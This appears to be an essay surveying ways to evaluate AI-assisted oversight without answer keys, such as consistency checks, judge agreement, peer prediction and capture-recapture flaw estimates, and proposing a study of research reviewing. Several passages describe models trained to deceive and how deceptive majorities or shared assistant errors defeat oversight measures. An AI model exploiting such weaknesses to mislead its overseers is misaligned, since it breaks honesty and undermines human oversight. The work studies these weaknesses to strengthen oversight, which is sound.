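
If a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers must be wrong, but consistent answers can easily be wrong too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of finance questions, with the text reworded or the options reordered. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across versions, and most of those were identical in every version. Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. That reduction is useful, but most of the errors would have remained, and passing the consistency check would have given people a reason to trust them.

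Researchers can use forecasts to test whether consistent answers tend to be accurate, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models related questions about future events. One rule concerned conditional probabilities. A model that gives a drug a 50% chance of a safety review, and a 40% chance of withdrawal if there is one, should give a 20% chance to both happening. Violations of this rule had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. A simpler rule, that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%, was a much worse indicator of error, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions.

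Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because better models tend to have more of both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, that kind became rarer, but the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question also passes several of the checks. Consistency is therefore better evidence of accuracy in a model that has not been trained to be consistent.

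Research reports allow similar checks. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) uses a standard form for judging bias in medical trials. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in five areas and follow rules to combine those ratings into an overall one. Under one rule, the overall rating can't be better than the rating for the worst area. A reviewer who finds a high risk of bias in how a trial assigned its patients, but a low risk overall, has got at least one of those two ratings wrong.

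### Agreement between judges

If two judges disagree about a report, they can't both be right about it. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that complete agreement rules out nothing, because both judges may be right about all, some or none of the reports.

Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy if the judges make their mistakes independently, but often they don't. The two models in the finance study gave consistent wrong answers to the same 159 items, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45 shared mistakes.

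Help from the same assistant raises agreement further. Suppose two reviewers each give the right yes-or-no verdict on 70% of reports and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

Suppose two reviewers are each right about 70% of reports and agree with each other on 58%. Both then adopt an assistant's verdict on the same half of the reports. They agree on all of those and on 58% of the others, so their overall agreement rises to 79%. The assistant is also right 70% of the time, so neither reviewer becomes more accurate, but a study that used agreement as its measure would report a gain of 21 percentage points.

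Studies of people who label text with AI help give reason to expect this. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that people tend to confirm any plausible label a model suggests, which can change the labels and later evaluations that rely on them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) therefore has people record their own judgement before they see the model's, so researchers can measure agreement on the first judgements and count how many people changed their minds. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows people two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion. That might reduce the influence of a single suggestion, although raters in Jain's fact-checking study gained nothing from seeing a case for each verdict.

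### Predicting what others will report

Peer prediction rewards a report for helping to predict other reports. It comes from economic research on how to get honest answers that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One participant's report is the source and another's is the target. A separate model, which can be much weaker than both, estimates how likely the target's report is before and after reading the source's:

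Score = log Pr(target's report | source's report) − log Pr(target's report)

Suppose the predicting model assigns a 40% chance to Ben's review containing a certain complaint about the sample, and an 80% chance once it is given Ana's review. If Ben does make the complaint, Ana's score is log 2, or about 0.69. If her review had lowered the estimate to 20%, her score would have been −0.69.

If everyone starts with the same beliefs about how reports are related, and certain other assumptions hold, no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately when starting beliefs differ, provided the groups are large and diverse enough. The guarantee covers only honesty, so a participant can satisfy it by sincerely reporting a mistaken belief.

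Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again on peer prediction scores. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, the scores separated honest from deceptive answers better as the capability gap between the predicting model and the answering models widened, even when the answering models were more than 100 times larger. Small models that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the answers came from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor relies heavily on the answer it is given, so whether that answer is honest or misleading has a large effect on its predictions.

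Very few oversight methods seem to improve as the gap widens, so this result is encouraging. But the scores followed accuracy only in some subjects. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers also scored better than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller predicting model was more robust to deceptive majorities.

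It is also a problem if most reviewers accept the same mistaken theory, because their reports then predict each other well and score well. A dissenter who is right can score well too, but only if the dissenting report helps the predictor forecast the others' mistake.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Capture-recapture was developed to count animals. Ecologists mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Two reviewers' lists of flaws can serve as the two catches. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws they find and m is the number that both find, the estimated total is:

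N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose Ana finds 20 flaws and Ben finds 15, with 10 in common. Ana found 10 of Ben's 15, so she seems to find about two thirds of all the flaws. If her 20 are two thirds of the total, the total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain unfound.

We can learn this without an answer key only if the reviewers find flaws independently and every flaw is about equally easy to find. The table shows what happens when these conditions fail or when some reported flaws aren't real.

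| Case | Ana | Ben | Both | Estimated total | Found by either | Apparently unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Shared assistant | 20 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Five invented flaws each | 25 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 30 easy flaws and 30 hard ones | 30 | 30 | 25 | 36 | 35 | 1 |

If a shared assistant points both reviewers to the same flaws, the overlap rises from 10 to 14. The estimated total then drops to about 21 flaws, which is the number the reviewers have found, so the review looks complete. But together they have found four fewer flaws than they did without the assistant.

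When reviewers invent different flaws, the effect is the opposite, because those flaws lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. Someone therefore has to confirm that each flaw is real before counting it.

In the last case, there are 60 real flaws, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nearly all the flaws that both reviewers find are easy, so the estimated number of remaining flaws is one, when the actual number is about 25. This can happen even without an assistant, and the hard flaws may be the ones that matter most for safety.

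Some versions of the method allow for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they let bugs vary in difficulty, testers vary in skill, or both. These versions need more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum for suitable estimates. No version can count a kind of flaw that none of the reviewers can see.

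The lack of reference answers also limits the evidence from real software inspections. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), an early study by Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects in any of them.

### A verdict after much longer study

Another standard is the verdict the same reviewer would reach with far more time. A reviewer might spend two hours on a research report, record a verdict, and later spend a week rerunning the analysis and reading earlier research. If reviewers' quick verdicts match their week-long verdicts more often with an assistant than without one, the assistant may have saved them much of that week's work.

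This standard suits fuzzy tasks because it doesn't penalise a reviewer for unusual priorities. Someone who values originality over reliability will probably still do so after a week, so the comparison shows whether the quick verdict served that person's own aims.

However, people may spend the week defending what they first wrote, much as Recchia's freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers while researching them. A reviewer who accepted an assistant's mistake on the first day could still believe it at the end of the week, and the two verdicts would then match because of that mistake.

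Having different people do the long study without the assistant avoids this problem but brings back differences in priorities, which the researchers can reduce by agreeing on the criteria beforehand. More time also doesn't solve every problem, because studying a safety report for a week won't reveal an aim that the model never showed in any of the tests.

### AI reviews against paid experts

In a blind comparison, judges decide which of two pieces of work is better without being told where either came from. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used this method to compare reviews of academic papers. In its main results, the AI review ranked above the human one in 87 to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each area of reviewing.

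The papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the human reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

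*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as its main judge because it came from a different company. GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review with search won all 132 pairs that had a winner. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair was by an AI, and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30.

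AI models may prefer AI writing, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage both after this change and when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length.

They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that claims were found to be wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the AI reviews without search, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. This is better evidence of quality than the preferences, because a fluent but false claim counts against the review.

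However, the check covers only the points the reviews make. A review that makes ten true but minor points passes even if it misses the paper's one fatal flaw, and it does better than a shorter review that finds the flaw but makes one mistake elsewhere. GPT-5.5 might not have noticed the omission either when it chose the better review overall, because it saw only the two reviews. When it also had the paper, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, but it could have missed the same flaw as Claude. The editors had not read the papers, so they could judge whether a review looked thorough and useful but had little chance of noticing what it left out.

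*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other critics' objections, including that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have known the papers' fields. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, which would be the most direct test of advice to authors.

Judging each point in a review separately can give a less one-sided result. At Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), expert scientists judged reviews of other papers this way, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers. The model and the papers were different, so the judging method may explain only part of the contrast.

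King and Worthington's study also lacks a condition in which people review with AI help, so it can't show whether people would add anything to the AI's reviews.

### Carrying results over from tasks with answers

Researchers could instead develop an oversight method on tasks with reference answers and then use it on tasks without them. The argument is that whatever makes the method work on the first tasks also applies to the new ones. For example, showing beginners quotations without a verdict helped them check facts. The same method would help reviewers of research reports only if they could understand the quotations and the AI chose good ones even when its conclusion was wrong.

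The judges' mistakes also need to have similar causes. More evidence helps someone who lacks a fact, but may not help someone who applies the wrong standard. If a developer trained the model using automatic tests for code and human approval for reports, its remaining errors may also be much more persuasive in reports than in code.

Researchers can test the argument by holding out whole types of task. With eight types that have answer keys, they could develop the method on seven, freeze every instruction and threshold, and measure the gain on the eighth. They would then repeat this with each of the other types held out. Holding out random questions from all eight is a much weaker test, because the method could be tuned to each type.

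Testing on eight types gives only eight results, however many questions each type contains. If the method helped on all eight, it could still fail on up to 31% of other types, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes the eight are a random sample of the types that matter, which they can't be, because they all have answer keys and the target task doesn't.

Nobody appears to have tested human oversight in an experiment with no reference answer at all. The closest evidence concerns methods for getting true answers out of models without reliable labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient because truth is the most prominent feature, right and wrong examples are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can give.

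The researchers removed these conveniences one at a time, by adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, making nearly all the training examples safe, or mixing maths with political opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, not even those that learned from easier, labelled tasks. Safety reports could easily have all three difficulties at once.

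The peer prediction results are also a reason not to assume that a method that works in some subjects will work in others. The method's correlation with accuracy was at least 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology but negative in general knowledge. Someone who had tested it only on the first three would have had no reason to expect this.

### A study of research reviewing

No single measure is good enough, but a study can combine measures that fail in different ways. Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant helps people decide if the evidence in an AI-written research report supports its main conclusion. They could proceed as follows:

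1. Collect 100 reports with their data and code, before testing any assistant on them, so that nobody picks reports on which a model happens to fail.
2. Choose three assistants of clearly different strength, including one that outperforms the reviewers on similar tasks with known answers.
3. Randomly assign two reviewers to each report in each of four conditions: unaided, or with one of the three assistants. Everyone gets two hours, and assisted reviewers record a first verdict before they see any help.
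4. Have each assistant judge every report alone.
5. Have two other specialists study each report for a week, without the assistants or the earlier reviews, and agree on a verdict.
6. For 30 of the reports, remove an important control experiment and have new reviewers in every condition, and each assistant, rate the weakened copy.

This takes 800 two-hour reviews of the original reports, plus 200 person-weeks (about four working years) of specialist work, which accounts for most of the cost. The reviews are feasible, since Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that gave human reviewers AI assistance on roughly 20,000 reviews.

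The main measure is how often reviewers' verdicts match the specialists', which is misleading if both groups make the same mistakes. The check that uses weakened copies doesn't depend on the specialists. A copy with less evidence should not get a higher average rating than the original report, whatever rating the original deserves. A reviewer who gives every report the same rating would pass this check but would match the specialists poorly.

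The researchers could add an interview in which reviewers explain their verdicts without the assistant's help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar for staff at AI companies, who would have to explain AI-assisted work to independent auditors. An interview can expose a reviewer who copied a verdict, but a reviewer can understand a report well and still be wrong about it.

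Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish what would count as failure. One reasonable rule is that the method fails if reviewers with the strongest assistant match the specialists no more often than the better of two alternatives, unaided reviewers and that assistant alone. It also fails if help makes people more likely to rate a weakened copy above the original. Hypothetical results for the main measure might look like this:

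| Verdicts that match the specialists' (%) | Weak assistant | Middle assistant | Strong assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Assistant alone | 58 | 70 | 82 |
| Assisted reviewers | 69 | 74 | 80 |
| Gain over the better single source | 7 | 4 | −2 |

The strong assistant raises reviewers' scores by 18 points, but the method fails by the published rule because the assistant alone scores higher than reviewers using it. The study would have found no benefit from adding people to the strong assistant, but it would not have shown that they made its verdicts worse, because with 100 reports the standard error of each gain would be around five points. If the researchers had tested only the weak and middle assistants, they would have reported two small gains.
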